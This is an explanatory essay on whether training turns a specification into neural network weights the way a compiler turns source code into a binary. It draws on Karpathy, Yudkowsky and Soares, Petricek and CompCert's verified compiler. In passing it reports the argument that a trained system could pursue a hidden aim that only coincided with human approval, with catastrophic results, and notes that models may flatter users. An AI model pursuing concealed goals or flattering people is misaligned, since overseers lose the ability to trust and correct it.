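# The compiler analogy: whether training translates a specification into neural network weights

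## How source code becomes a binary and how data becomes weights

The compiler analogy compares training a neural network to compiling a program. A compiler translates a programmer's text into instructions a processor can run. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers automatically. In both cases, people write something fairly short, and a machine does a long stretch of mechanical work that produces a file of numbers no person typed. Hardly anyone concludes from this that compiled software is beyond human control, but many people conclude that about neural networks, and the analogy is a reason to ask them why they treat the two differently.

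Both processes have small versions that a reader can work through by hand, and much of the later argument depends on details visible in them.

### Compiling one line of C

This is a complete function in the programming language C:

```
int add(int x, int y) {
  return x + y;
}
```

The text is a source program, and its specification is "return the sum of the two inputs". A specification is a statement of what a system must do, made independently of the finished system, that people can use to judge whether the system is right or wrong. A source program can fail to match its specification. If the programmer mistypes the line as `x - y`, the text is still valid C, but it no longer returns the sum. It is still a definite program because the semantics of C, the rules that fix which behaviour a program text stands for, give it a meaning. Those rules existed before anyone wrote this function, and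 they apply to every C program.

The blogger gapry (2026), in *Study Notes*, ran this function through Clang, a widely used C compiler, on a Linux machine with an x86-64 processor. With optimisation switched on, the result was two instructions, four bytes in all (each pair of characters below stands for one byte):

| Bytes | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8d 04 37 | lea | adds the two inputs and puts the result in eax, a storage slot inside the processor |
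| c3 | ret | goes back to whatever code called the function |

A binary contains the machine instructions, stored as bytes, that a compiler produces from a source program. In practice, this takes several programs. *x86 Basics* (Wood, 2019) describes the usual sequence for C. The compiler turns the source into assembly language, a readable notation for machine instructions. An assembler then turns the assembly into bytes, and a linker joins the pieces into a file that can run. A disassembler turns bytes back into assembly.

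The compiler's output uses the instruction `lea` to add, even though the processor has an addition instruction called `add`. Matt Godbolt (2025) explains in *Addressing the adding situation* that `add` on this family of processors overwrites one of its two inputs with the result. `lea`, short for "load effective address", is meant for calculating a location in memory. Since that calculation often involves adding two numbers, `lea` also works for ordinary addition. It leaves both inputs unchanged and lets the compiler choose where to put the result. The programmer didn't specify which instruction to use and may not know that `lea` exists.

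With optimisation off, gapry got eight instructions for the same function, several of which only copy the inputs out to memory and back. So one source program can compile to quite different binaries. Different source programs can also compile to the same instructions. In *You can't fool the optimiser* (2025), Godbolt compiled four contrived ways of adding two numbers, including one that calls itself, for an ARM processor. All four became the same single add instruction, because the compiler first rewrites each routine into a simplified intermediate form, in which the four are identical.

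As for who wrote what: the programmer wrote the plus sign. Clang's developers wrote the rules that can turn a plus sign into `lea`. The designers of the Linux platform decided which slots hold the inputs and which holds the result. Nobody wrote the four bytes. Still, anyone who doubts them has a way to settle the matter, which is to work out what `lea` does with two inputs and compare it with what the semantics of C attach to `x + y`. (Compiler researchers use the term semantic preservation for a match of this kind that holds on every input.)

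### Training a network with one weight

Weights are the numbers in a neural network that training sets and that determine its behaviour. The smallest possible network, y = wx, has one weight, w. It multiplies the input number x by w to get the output y.

Suppose someone supplies two examples, one in which input 1 should give output 2 and another in which input 2 should give output 4. The source of the inputs, here small whole numbers, is called the training distribution. Training starts from an arbitrary weight, say w = 0.5, which gives outputs of 0.5 and 1, both too low.

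To improve on this, the procedure needs a measure of how bad the outputs are. That measure is the loss, a number for how far a network's outputs on given examples are from the wanted ones. A common choice is to square each error and take the average:

L(w) = ½ [(w·1 − 2)² + (w·2 − 4)²]

At w = 0.5 the errors are −1.5 and −3, so the loss is ½ (2.25 + 9) = 5.625.

Gradient descent then changes the weight in small steps, each chosen to lower the loss. Calculus supplies the direction. The slope of the loss is

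dL/dw = (w·1 − 2)·1 + (w·2 − 4)·2

which at w = 0.5 comes to −1.5 − 6 = −7.5. A negative slope means that the loss falls as w rises, so w should go up. How far it goes depends on a step size that a person picks beforehand. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × (−7.5) = 1.25. The outputs are now 1.25 and 2.5, and the loss has dropped to about 1.41.

The rest is repetition:

| Steps taken | w | Outputs for 1 and 2 | Loss |
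|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 5.625 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 and 2.5 | 1.406 |
| 2 | 1.625 | 1.625 and 3.25 | 0.352 |
| 3 | 1.8125 | 1.8125 and 3.625 | 0.088 |

Each step halves the distance to 2, and after ten steps w is about 1.9985.

A person chose the form y = wx, the two examples, the squared loss and the step size. Nobody wrote the 2 or the instruction "double the input", though the finished network very nearly doubles its input. Much of the dispute over the analogy is about whether supplying the examples amounts to writing that instruction.

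A typo has a different effect here than it had in C. Suppose the second target output is entered as 5 instead of 4. Training runs just as smoothly, and w settles at 2.4, the value with the lowest loss. The outputs are then 2.4 and 4.8, which match neither example.

### From one weight to a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It differs from y = wx mostly in size, and training one can take little human-written code. *microgpt* (Karpathy, 2026) is a single file of about 200 lines that trains a tiny language model on a list of people's names and then generates new ones.

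Part of the file sets out the architecture, which is the number of weights and the arithmetic that combines them with the input. This one has 4,192 weights, and the program fills them with random numbers. It then takes one name at a time. At each position, the network assigns a probability to each of 27 candidates (the letters, plus a marker for the edge of a name). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the character that came next, averaged over the name. Guessing uniformly among the 27 candidates gives a loss of about 3.3 per character, while giving the right character a probability of one half gives 0.69. The program computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and adjusts all the weights slightly using Adam, a refinement of gradient descent. It does this a thousand times.

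"Everything else is just efficiency," Karpathy writes at the top of the file, and large models add a great deal to what the file contains. Companies seldom publish the details of their strongest models, but Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. *A Full Description of an LLM*, part of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), explains how that model is built. It has 405 billion weights. About 2.1 billion of them form a kind of dictionary, with 16,384 numbers for each of 128,256 tokens. The entry for "right" begins −0.00089, 0.0109, 0.00103, and nobody knows what those numbers mean. Another 126 layers of arithmetic follow the dictionary. Each layer contains a mechanism called attention, which lets the calculation at one word draw on the words before it. Meta's engineers took this mechanism from earlier research,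 above all a 2017 paper called *Attention Is All You Need*, but they did not decide what it should draw on. If the network uses neighbouring words to tell "right" as in direction from "right" as in correct, it does so because gradient descent set the weights that way.

The first and longest phase of training is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token of existing text. Pretraining Llama 3.1 405B took 15.6 trillion tokens and about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

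Pretraining produces a model that continues text but doesn't yet answer questions well, so developers train it further on narrower material. Lockwood, in *Llama 3.1*, lists the methods Meta used. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same prediction training on examples of good answers. In rejection sampling, the model produces several answers to a question and the developers keep the best-scoring one as a new training example. The last method, DPO (direct preference optimisation), uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable relative to the other. Developers also train models on graded answers, for instance to mathematics problems with a known solution. The computer scientist David Bau told Persuasion that the principle is to strengthen a network's connections when it gets an answer right and weaken them when it gets one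 wrong.

All of these methods adjust the weights to improve a score. At first the score depends on what people happened to write, and later it depends on which answers a rater preferred or a grader passed.

Even when image recognition was the leading application, trained networks were far larger than the code people wrote to produce them. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. The students they teach come to understand such code, but Lillicrap and Kording knew no one, themselves included, who could say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

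Lillicrap and Kording's explanation is about where the information comes from. Three rules are enough never to lose at tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a short list of rules that plays Go well. There is presumably no short description of how to recognise everyday objects either, because the world is full of particular facts that follow from no general principle. Balloons are rubber or foil, for example, and children and clowns tend to hold them. A network has to get those facts from its data. One line of text and the rules of C determine what the four bytes of the `add` function do. Most of what an image recogniser's weights do comes from the images, so the "source" for the weights has to include the data as well as the 100 lines. That data is hard to take in, and Lillicrap and Kording remark that one could read out every image and label to another person without that person grasping the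 whole.

### "Grown, not crafted"

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, turned this gap into the claim that started the present dispute. *Grown, Not Crafted*, the second chapter of their book, argues that modern AIs are unlike traditional software because engineers understand the process that produces them but not the result. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes the chapter: "Engineers failed at crafting AI, but eventually succeeded in growing it." Engineers can read ordinary software line by line, but nobody can do that with 500 billion numbers, as Kraus (2025) puts it in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Yudkowsky and Soares see a danger in this because training acts on a system's outward behaviour. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone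 Dies”* (2025) gives the book's comparison with evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked sugar and ended up with people who invent calorie-free sweeteners. A system trained to win human approval might likewise end up with some other aim that merely coincided with approval during training, and its developers could not find that aim by inspection. If the system were also far more capable than people, Yudkowsky and Soares expect the result to be human extinction. Kraus finds the evolutionary comparison weak, because evolution had no engineer who could pause it, run tests and make changes.

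One can accept the description without accepting the forecast. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has endorsed his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that these systems are "grown more than they are built". In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compared them to a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed around without knowing how it works.

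Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, as an example of crafted software. They write in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* that its engineers could have told you exactly what every number in it meant. The contrast with trained networks is real, but it depends on the engineers having the source program. Someone with only Deep Blue's binary would have had to work backwards, slowly and painfully. An unreadable file is therefore not enough to set trained networks apart from ordinary software. The difference would have to be whether the file was produced from something readable.

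In a footnote to their description of Llama, Yudkowsky and Soares compare published weights to published binary code, but say that an AI has no human-comprehensible source code to go with them. Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0* had taken the opposite view, treating the dataset as source code that training compiles. A translation needs an original whose meaning is settled beforehand, so that people can check the result against it. The statement `return x + y;` has such a meaning. It is much less clear that two pairs of numbers and a squared loss have one, or that 15.6 trillion tokens of text do, so training may not be a translation at all.

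## The argument that trained weights are no more ungoverned than a binary

Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, set out the mapping behind the compiler analogy in *Software 2.0*. In ordinary programming, which he calls Software 1.0, people write source code and a compiler turns it into a binary. In Software 2.0, the source code is usually a dataset that defines the desired behaviour and a neural network architecture that provides a rough skeleton. Training fills in the details. In Karpathy's words, it "compiles the dataset into the binary", which is the finished network.

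Karpathy used the mapping to predict how programmers would spend their time. If the dataset is the source code, then the people who collect, label and clean data are programmers. He expected teams to split between them and a smaller group that maintains the training code. When a network fails on a rare case, programmers add more labelled examples of that case and train again, rather than editing a line. He wondered who would build the editing tools for datasets, such as a program that points out images whose labels look wrong. He also asked whether there was room for a new GitHub (the main site where programmers store and share code) that would hold datasets and record each change to a label.

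None of this shows that people have neural networks under control. Karpathy counted it as a drawback that it is very hard to tell how large networks work. In many fields, he wrote, people would have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't. Networks can also fail silently, for instance by picking up biases from training data too large for anyone to examine properly.

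The essay also describes training as a search, which fits badly with compiling. A programmer who writes every line picks out "a specific point in program space", whereas someone who supplies a goal and an architecture picks out a region, which the optimisation then searches for a program that works. Soon after the essay appeared, Boykis (2017) quoted it in *Data ex machina* as saying that people specify "some constraints" on the program's behaviour. A later text has "some goal" instead, but many programs could qualify under either wording.

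Bornholt (2018), in *Can you train a neural network using an SMT solver?*, compared training to program synthesis, in which a computer generates a program from a specification of what it should do. He matched the weights to the program's text and the loss to its correctness. The second match is loose because a program either meets its specification or doesn't, whereas loss varies by degree.

### Software 3.0, and specifying versus verifying

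Karpathy has since changed the mapping. In a June 2025 talk, *Software Is Changing (Again)*, he added Software 3.0, in which people program a language model by writing to it in English. To sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable, for example, someone can write Python code, train a network on labelled reviews, or write a prompt that describes the task and includes a few examples. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, which a language model wrote from a later talk and Karpathy posted after reading it, describes the language model as an interpreter, a program that runs another program's text directly without first producing a binary. In this version of the analogy, the prompt is the program, and the weights, which were the compiled output in 2017, are part of what runs it. Any control a prompt gives its writer is added to what training produced, and the summary warns that the strongest models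 "do not come with a manual".

In his 2025 talk, Karpathy named Hugging Face, a site where people publish trained models, as the GitHub of Software 2.0, and compared fine-tuning an image generator to saving a change to a program. In 2017 he had expected such a repository to hold the data, but in his 2025 example people share and modify the weights, which the original mapping calls the binary.

Karpathy also told the audience that engineers at Tesla had deleted hand-written C++ code as neural networks took over its tasks one by one. Trencseni (2025), in *Karpathy: AI is changing Software Engineering*, doubts that this generalises, since the Linux kernel, Chrome and Word still run on hand-written logic. Karpathy said in an online discussion of the talk that his version numbers are categories and that all three kinds of software will coexist.

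Karpathy's *Verifiability*, a short post from November 2025, bears more directly on the analogy. He wrote that Software 1.0 easily automates what people can specify, while Software 2.0 easily automates what they can verify. By "verify" he means that an automatic process can score each attempt at a task. The network must also be able to start over and try many times. Mathematics and coding fit this description well, which he says is why models improved so fast at them. Without such a score, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that the network generalises.

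A compiler translates a program that nobody knows how to test just as readily as one that comes with a thousand tests, because it needs only the text and the semantics of the language. If training were compilation, it should not matter so much whether anyone can score the result. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* warns that verifying results could prove harder than training the models.

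### The argument in five steps

Karpathy's mapping becomes an argument about control when people use it to answer the "grown, not crafted" claim. Brendan Dixon, in *Fearing the Terminator* (2025), breaks the case in Yudkowsky and Soares's book into three steps: modern AI is grown, people lose control over what a grown thing becomes, and the resulting minds pursue goals of their own, with fatal results. The compiler analogy is a reply to the middle step. In full, it goes like this:

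1. Nobody wrote the instructions in a compiled binary.
2. Hardly anybody reads them.
3. People govern the binary all the same.
4. Trained weights don't differ from a binary in any way that matters here.
5. So people govern trained weights too.

The first two premises are clearly also true of weights. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have no idea how to choose good values for them in advance. Premises 3 and 4 are the interesting ones.

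Oliver Steele compares trained weights to compiled programs in *Reading Made-Up Minds*. He starts from an old objection to neural networks, which he finds in Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1988 epilogue to *Perceptrons* and again in Yudkowsky, that what a network knows is stored as a mass of numbers with no visible meaning. A compiled program looks just as meaningless in a hex editor, which displays a file's raw bytes, yet nobody concludes from this that software can only be grown. According to Steele, the difference is one of history, because people know that a compiled program had a source only because somebody wrote one. He describes learning as "a compiler whose source is data".

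Steele then concedes that the source a network was compiled from "never existed as text at all", that nobody can write the weights by hand, and that nothing suggests anyone ever will. But he objects to inferring "can't understand" from "can't author". Engineers who have a binary but no source work backwards with a decompiler, and interpretability researchers have begun to recover pieces of what networks compute in a similar way. They can also alter a network's behaviour without retraining it, much as a programmer can patch a binary without recompiling. Steele therefore argues that researchers can now adjust a network by means other than learning, though learning is still the only practical way to build one.

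Steele defends the idea that people can come to understand networks, but doesn't claim that networks do what their developers wanted. Someone could understand every part of a network and still be appalled by it.

Others have pressed parts of the same argument with less care. The blogger segyges, in *Do We Understand How Neural Networks Work?*, writes that a network is "some code or math, and we wrote it down". That is true of the 200 lines of Karpathy's *microgpt*, but not of the 4,192 weights that come out when the file runs. Dixon prefers to say that networks are "gathered, not grown", because engineers guide a well-defined process that extracts correlations from text. Yet he agrees that the engineers don't know what the resulting numbers mean and can't identify which of them led to a particular output. Those are the facts that "grown" was meant to convey, so the disagreement there is mostly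 about the verb. (Dixon's main quarrel with the book is over whether such a system could have a mind.)

The compiler view can also serve purposes unrelated to danger, such as arguments about copyright. Tesio (2021), in *A decompiler for artificial neural networks*, calls a network a "statistically programmed" machine and its model a derivative work of the training data. To prove it, he published a tool meant to reconstruct the dataset from the weights, and tried it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. He later apologised for flawed claims about the decompiling. When he announced the project as Shamar, in *#AI demystified*, someone replied that it sounded more like lossy compression than compilation. The distinction matters beyond copyright because a compressed photograph preserves some of the original, but the original was never a set of instructions, so the compressed file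 can't be a correct or incorrect implementation of it.

### Four senses of "governed"

Whether the five steps work depends on what it means to govern a file of numbers. People use the word, and near-synonyms such as "control", for at least four things:

| Sense | Meaning | The compiled `add` function | A trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authored | Someone wrote it | A programmer wrote the source, and nobody wrote the bytes | People wrote the architecture and training code, and nobody wrote the weights |
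| Readable | Someone can read it | Easily in the source, more slowly in the bytes | Researchers can read fragments |
| Answerable | A stated requirement settles what counts as an error | "Return the sum of the two inputs" | For some tasks, such as arithmetic with a known answer |
| Guaranteed | Something ensures that the requirement is met | A correct compiler covers the step from source to bytes | Training lowers a loss on examples, which is not the same |

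Authorship, readability, accountability and correctness don't always occur together. Nobody wrote the 2 that training arrives at in the one-weight network y = wx, but anyone can read it and see that the network doubles its input. An employee is answerable for their work though nobody authored the employee. A programmer who types `x - y` where the sum was wanted has written a readable function that is wrong, and a correct compiler will faithfully translate the mistake into the binary.

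That last case also shows that software can be judged by two standards: whether the bytes correctly implement the source, and whether the source does what it was supposed to do. A compiler is meant to ensure only the first. If someone enters 5 instead of 4 as a training target and w settles at 2.4, the optimisation has worked correctly, and the mistake is obvious only to someone who already knows that the network was meant to double its input.

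"Nobody wrote the instructions" is about authorship, and it is true of a binary's bytes but false of its source. "Hardly anybody reads them" is about readability, and it too is true only of the bytes, which people don't read because they can read the source instead. When people say that a binary is governed all the same, they mean that there is a fact about what the program should do, and that they have reason to think the program does it. They can't mean that somebody wrote or read the bytes, since the argument has just denied that. So premise 3 relies on the answerable and guaranteed senses of "governed".

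Premise 4 then has to hold in those senses too. The evidence for it is that weights and binaries are both long files of numbers that nobody wrote or reads. That makes them alike in the authored and readable senses, but it doesn't support the claim that weights are answerable or guaranteed. Anyone defending the conclusion has to argue separately that training data specifies a requirement and that training meets it.

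### What the argument does establish

The first three premises, without premise 4, are still enough to refute the inference from "nobody wrote it by hand and nobody reads it" to "nobody governs it". If that inference were valid, ordinary compiled software would be ungoverned, and it isn't. The inference therefore fails for neural networks too. This refutation is useful because the inference is common, and anyone who thinks that networks are out of control now needs a reason other than the absence of a human author.

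Careful opponents of this argument can point to specific gaps between training and compilation. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the lack of a source that humans can comprehend. Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, weighs their metaphor and points to two other gaps. Developers know the value of every weight in a language model but not how the weights produce its behaviour, and the models acquire abilities that nobody explicitly trained them to have. He imagines a machine of cogs and levers that people adjust until it gives off certain patterns of exhaust fumes. To their surprise, the machine can now also drive. They don't know which cogs and levers make it go forward or backward, or why training it on fumes made it able to drive.

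Trott's example is also about answerability, though he doesn't put it that way. The builders said what the fumes should look like but nothing about driving, so if the machine backs into a hedge, it violates no stated requirement. Similarly, pretraining sets a precise requirement for a language model's prediction at each token, but none about whether the model should flatter its user.

The resemblance between trained weights and a binary does not show that people govern the weights. A program downloaded from a stranger without source code is also a binary, and might even be byte for byte the same as a file from a trusted company, but most people would hesitate to run it. They are comfortable with the company's copy because of the source behind it and the people who tested it. A pessimist can therefore agree that weights are like a binary and say that they are like the stranger's.

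Having the file gives people some advantages. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose made what she called the white box argument, that neural networks are "just a special type of computer program", which people can analyse and manipulate at essentially no cost. Critics answered that seeing a file is different from understanding it. Few software engineers would call a terabyte of compiled code transparent, even though they could inspect every bit and step through every instruction.

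In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes was tired of arguing about whether neural networks are black boxes or white boxes, and proposed two facts that both sides should accept. The first is that if a language model reliably outputs "apple" after a certain prompt, it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it didn't output "banana". The Linux kernel's maintainers could usually answer a similar question about their code quickly, often in minutes. The second is that researchers can view every weight in a network and run gradient descent on all of them, which nobody can do with a mouse's neurons.

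Byrnes doesn't think either fact is enough to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic, and this seems right. The kernel comparison is about readability, and weights are much harder to read than software that comes with its source. Gradient descent makes weights easier to change than a binary in one respect, because a developer can train a network towards new behaviour without first working out how it produces its current behaviour. But this only helps a developer who can tell whether a change was an improvement, which requires a standard to judge it by.

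### Whether a trained network is software at all

Some opponents reject premise 4 from the other direction and say that AI isn't software. They define software as understandable instructions that people write after deciding what they want a computer to do. Programmers can test each part against cases specified in advance and change the source if a test fails. By contrast, a wedding photo isn't software, even though people take, edit and store it with software. If it turns out badly, they blame the photographer, and they have no source code from which to recreate the wedding. Opponents say a trained model is like the photo because software produced it and runs it, but the model itself is a huge set of numbers that no human chose. Developers often don't know in advance what it will be able to do, and when it misbehaves, they usually train it a bit more or reword the prompt rather than change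 the original data.

Programmers have raised good objections to the claim that trained weights are less governed than a binary. Running a network means executing code line by line, and most software contains data as well as instructions. Other programs generate plenty of ordinary code. Hardware faults and corrupted data can make even a correctly written program fail. People can also write tests for a network, and if they fix the random numbers it uses, the same input will give the same output every time.

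One objection is that someone could paste all the weights into a C file as constants and compile it, which would produce a binary by anyone's definition. This shows that a network can be software. But the network would behave exactly as it did before, so it would be odd if changing the file format brought it under the developer's control. The example therefore counts against any version of the compiler argument that relies on the word "binary".

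One version of the "not software" view survives these objections. An AI system is software in roughly the way that a human being is chemistry. The description is true but doesn't help much in explaining why the system did something. Understanding every matrix multiplication in a language model explains its behavior about as well as knowing chemistry explains why a friend changed jobs. This is a claim about which concepts are useful, and it leaves open whether people could govern such a system by other means.

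Engineers can build reliable machines out of parts that sometimes fail by measuring how often each part fails and adding backups until the whole meets a target. They can treat a neural network as another unreliable part and surround it with ordinary code that checks its outputs, limits what it can do and takes over when its inputs look unfamiliar. A driving system, for example, might run several networks on separate sensors and act on the most cautious reading. Such a design has a stated requirement and something that helps enforce it, but both belong to the system around the network, not to its weights. A factory can similarly measure and catch its workers' mistakes, but this doesn't mean that it designed the workers or can predict what they will do outside work.

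### Running, constructing, understanding and verifying

Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, asks which operations people perform on programs and whether they can perform the same ones on neural networks. This lets him avoid the question of what software really is. He borrows the approach from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who held that a concept means nothing more than the operations people perform with it. On this view, length measured with a ruler is a different concept from length measured by how long light takes to cross a distance, even though people use one word for both.

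Petricek finds almost no difference between running a program and running a neural network, since both take inputs, carry out a long series of instructions and produce an output. He does find differences in how they are built, understood and verified. People write a program's logic, but they obtain a network by adjusting numbers to fit sample data. To understand a program, a person can study the code or ask whoever wrote it, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for a deep network. With enough work, someone can prove that a program matches its specification. For a network, they can prove that the arithmetic is done correctly, but Petricek calls proving anything about what the network does "tricky".

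Scale alone does not explain the difference. Petricek discusses a 2019 paper by Florian Boge and Paul Grünke, who compared deep networks with the enormous simulations that physicists use at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. Nobody can understand one of those simulations in full. But programmers wrote every line and chose every constant, so for any piece there should be somebody who knows, or once knew, what it is for, whereas to account for a single weight in a network, one would have to retrace the entire learning process.

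An advocate of the compiler analogy could object that Petricek compares networks with source programs, when the analogy is about binaries. Nobody decided to put the byte 37 in the compiled `add` function. The objection is fair, but the analogy still fails, because a person can trace that byte back through Clang's choice of `lea` to the plus sign that the programmer typed, and can check each step. The first number in Llama's entry for "right" is the result of a very long series of small adjustments to a random starting value, and at no point did anyone decide what the number should do.

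Petricek compares programs and neural networks to two early methods of measuring temperature. Mercury thermometers fail at high heat, so the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much small clay cylinders shrank in them. Because the two methods worked over different ranges, he had trouble converting between their scales, and his table put the melting point of silver at 4,717 °F instead of 1,763 °F. In principle, a third method that overlapped with both could have connected the scales. Petricek wondered whether any way of constructing, understanding or verifying would work equally well for programs and networks, and in 2020 he thought the answer was certainly not yet.

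Such a method exists for programs and binaries. If the compiler is correct, a result proved about the source program also applies to the binary, so nobody has to prove it again.

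## What a correct compiler preserves

Xavier Leroy and colleagues at INRIA, a French computer science institute, built such a compiler. CompCert translates C for software on which lives depend, such as flight controls, and it comes with a proof that it translates correctly. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step, has checked that proof. Its subject is semantic preservation, which means that compiled code behaves only in ways the source program allows, on every input. The theorem in the manual for CompCert goes roughly like this:

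> For any source program S, if the compiler turns S into code C without reporting an error, then C's observable behavior improves on one of the behaviors S allows.

The observable behaviour of a program is the record of its inputs and outputs, in order, plus whether it stops and, if so, whether normally or on an error. It also includes any access to memory that the programmer labelled `volatile`, often because the address belongs to a device. Running time and memory use don't count, so a compiled program could satisfy the theorem and still be much too slow for its job. The choice of instructions doesn't count either, because nobody outside the processor can see whether Clang added two numbers with `lea` or `add`.

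A source program can allow more than one behaviour. For example, C doesn't fix the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. If a function has two arguments and evaluating each one prints a word, the words may appear in either order, and the compiler picks one.

"Improves" applies to programs that do something the language doesn't define, such as dividing by zero, which Leroy calls "going wrong". If a program divides by zero but never uses the result, the compiler may remove the division, and the compiled program then runs to the end. This counts as an improvement, but the term doesn't cover giving better answers than the programmer asked for.

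The theorem also allows the compiler to reject programs. As Leroy points out, a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem but be useless. The theorem excludes a compiler that accepts a program and silently produces the wrong code.

### Five versions of preservation

Leroy (2009), in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, distinguishes five properties that "preservation" might mean. He writes S ⇓ B to mean that program S can run with observable behaviour B. A program is safe if none of its possible behaviours goes wrong.

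| | Property | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For all B: S ⇓ B if and only if C ⇓ B | Source and compiled code have exactly the same behaviours |
| 2 | If S is safe, then for all B: C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B | Whatever the compiled code does, a safe source could have done |
| 3 | For all B that don't go wrong: S ⇓ B implies C ⇓ B | Whatever the source does without going wrong, the compiled code does |
| 4 | If S satisfies Spec, then C satisfies Spec | The compiled code meets a given specification if the source does |
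| 5 | If S is safe, then C is safe | Compiling introduces no crashes |

Property 1 is too strict for a real compiler because it forbids both choosing one order for evaluating the arguments and dropping the useless division. Property 2 permits both. Property 3 is equivalent to property 2 when both languages are deterministic, meaning that each program has only one behaviour for given inputs. Leroy proved property 3 because it is easier to prove, since the proof can follow the source program as it runs.

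Property 4 matters most for whether people govern a binary. Spec can be any condition on observable behaviour, such as "never open the valve while the pump is running". Property 4 follows from property 2. If S satisfies Spec, meaning that S is safe and all its behaviours meet the condition, then by property 2 every behaviour of C is also a possible behaviour of S. So C is safe too, and all its behaviours meet the condition.

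That argument works whatever the condition is. The compiler's developers prove property 2 once, without knowing about the valve or the pump, and their users get property 4 for every requirement they can state about observable behaviour, including requirements they think of years after the compiler was finished.

### A compiler small enough to prove

The proof for C is enormous, but the idea behind it can be explained in a page. McCarthy and Painter (1967), in *Correctness of a Compiler for Arithmetic Expressions*, proved a compiler correct for a language with only constants, variables and addition. Hutton and Bahr (2017), in *Compiling a 50-Year Journey*, call it the first paper on compiler verification. McCarthy and Painter's machine does arithmetic in a single register and has to store intermediate results in memory, which complicates the bookkeeping. *Module demo*, a short file on Leroy's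 website, has a simpler version for a stack machine.

A stack machine keeps a pile of numbers and works at the top of it. Three instructions are enough here:

- `PushConst n` puts the number n on top.
- `PushVar v` puts the current value of the variable v on top.
- `Add` takes the top two numbers off and puts their sum on.

The language has three kinds of expression. For each kind, the semantics give a value and the compiler has one translation rule (a and b stand for any smaller expressions):

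| Expression | Its value | Compiled code |
|---|---|---|
| a constant n | n | `PushConst n` |
| a variable v | the current value of v | `PushVar v` |
| a + b | the value of a plus the value of b | the code for a, then the code for b, then `Add` |

The middle column doesn't refer to the machine and the right-hand column doesn't refer to values, so the two could disagree.

Take x + (y + 2). The compiler applies the third rule, which sends it off to compile x and then y + 2, and the second of these needs the third rule again. The result is five instructions. If x is 5 and y is 1, they run like this:

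| Instruction | Stack afterwards, top first |
|---|---|
| `PushVar x` | 5 |
| `PushVar y` | 1, 5 |
| `PushConst 2` | 2, 1, 5 |
| `Add` | 3, 5 |
| `Add` | 8 |

The semantics also give 5 + (1 + 2) = 8, so the compiler has passed a test on one expression with one pair of values. The claim to prove is that, for every expression and any values of its variables, running the compiled code on an empty stack leaves only the expression's value on the stack.

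The method is induction. One shows that the claim holds for constants and variables, then shows that it holds for a + b whenever it holds for a and for b. Tried directly, this fails. When the machine gets to the code for b, the stack isn't empty, because the value of a is already on it. The remedy is to prove something stronger:

*Whatever is already on the stack, and whatever code comes next, running the code for an expression puts its value on top, leaves the rest of the stack alone and carries on with the code that comes next.*

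There are three cases.

1. **Constants.** The code is `PushConst n`. It puts n on top and touches nothing else, and n is the value of the expression.
2. **Variables.** The code is `PushVar v`. It puts the current value of v on top, and that is the value of the expression.
3. **Sums.** Assume the statement for a and for b. The code for a runs first and, by assumption, puts the value of a on top of whatever was there. The code for b then puts the value of b on top of that. `Add` replaces the two numbers with their sum, which is the value of a + b, and everything underneath is as it was.

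Starting with an empty stack and no further code gives the original claim.

The proof covers even expressions nobody has tried, because every expression consists of constants and variables joined by finitely many plus signs. Cases 1 and 2 cover the constants and variables. Case 3 covers any sum of those, then any sum of the results, and so on up to the whole expression. The compiler uses the same three rules even for an expression with a million plus signs. The proof doesn't depend on particular values of x and y, so it holds for all of them.

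Unlike a proof, a test can miss a mistake in the compiler. *Module demo* also compiles a − b, into the code for a, the code for b, an instruction that flips the sign of the top number, and `Add`. If the developer forgot the sign flip, every test in which b is 0 would still pass. A sensible tester would try other numbers and find the mistake, but that depends on picking an input that shows it. Someone attempting the proof would get stuck at the subtraction case, because they'd have to show that a + b always equals a − b.

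### From three rules to C

C has loops, memory, pointers and recursive functions, and CompCert also rewrites programs to make them faster. To make the proof manageable, Leroy's team split the translation into 15 passes through 8 intermediate languages, each with its own semantics. They proved separately that each pass preserves the program's behaviour, so the whole chain preserves it too.

Since a C program can run forever, the proofs need induction on the text of an expression and also an argument that covers execution step by step. For each pass, the team defined when a state of the original program matches a state of the translated one. They showed that whenever the original takes a step, the translation can take steps with the same visible effects and end up in a matching state.

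Finding the right definition is the hard part. One pass, for example, assigns the program's many temporary values to the processor's few registers. The obvious definition is that every value equals the contents of its register. But that becomes false as soon as two values share a register, and the whole purpose of the pass is to let them share when the program doesn't need both at once. The definition that works requires a match only for values the program might still read. (For the choice of registers itself, the team left the algorithm unproved and proved a small checker that inspects each result.)

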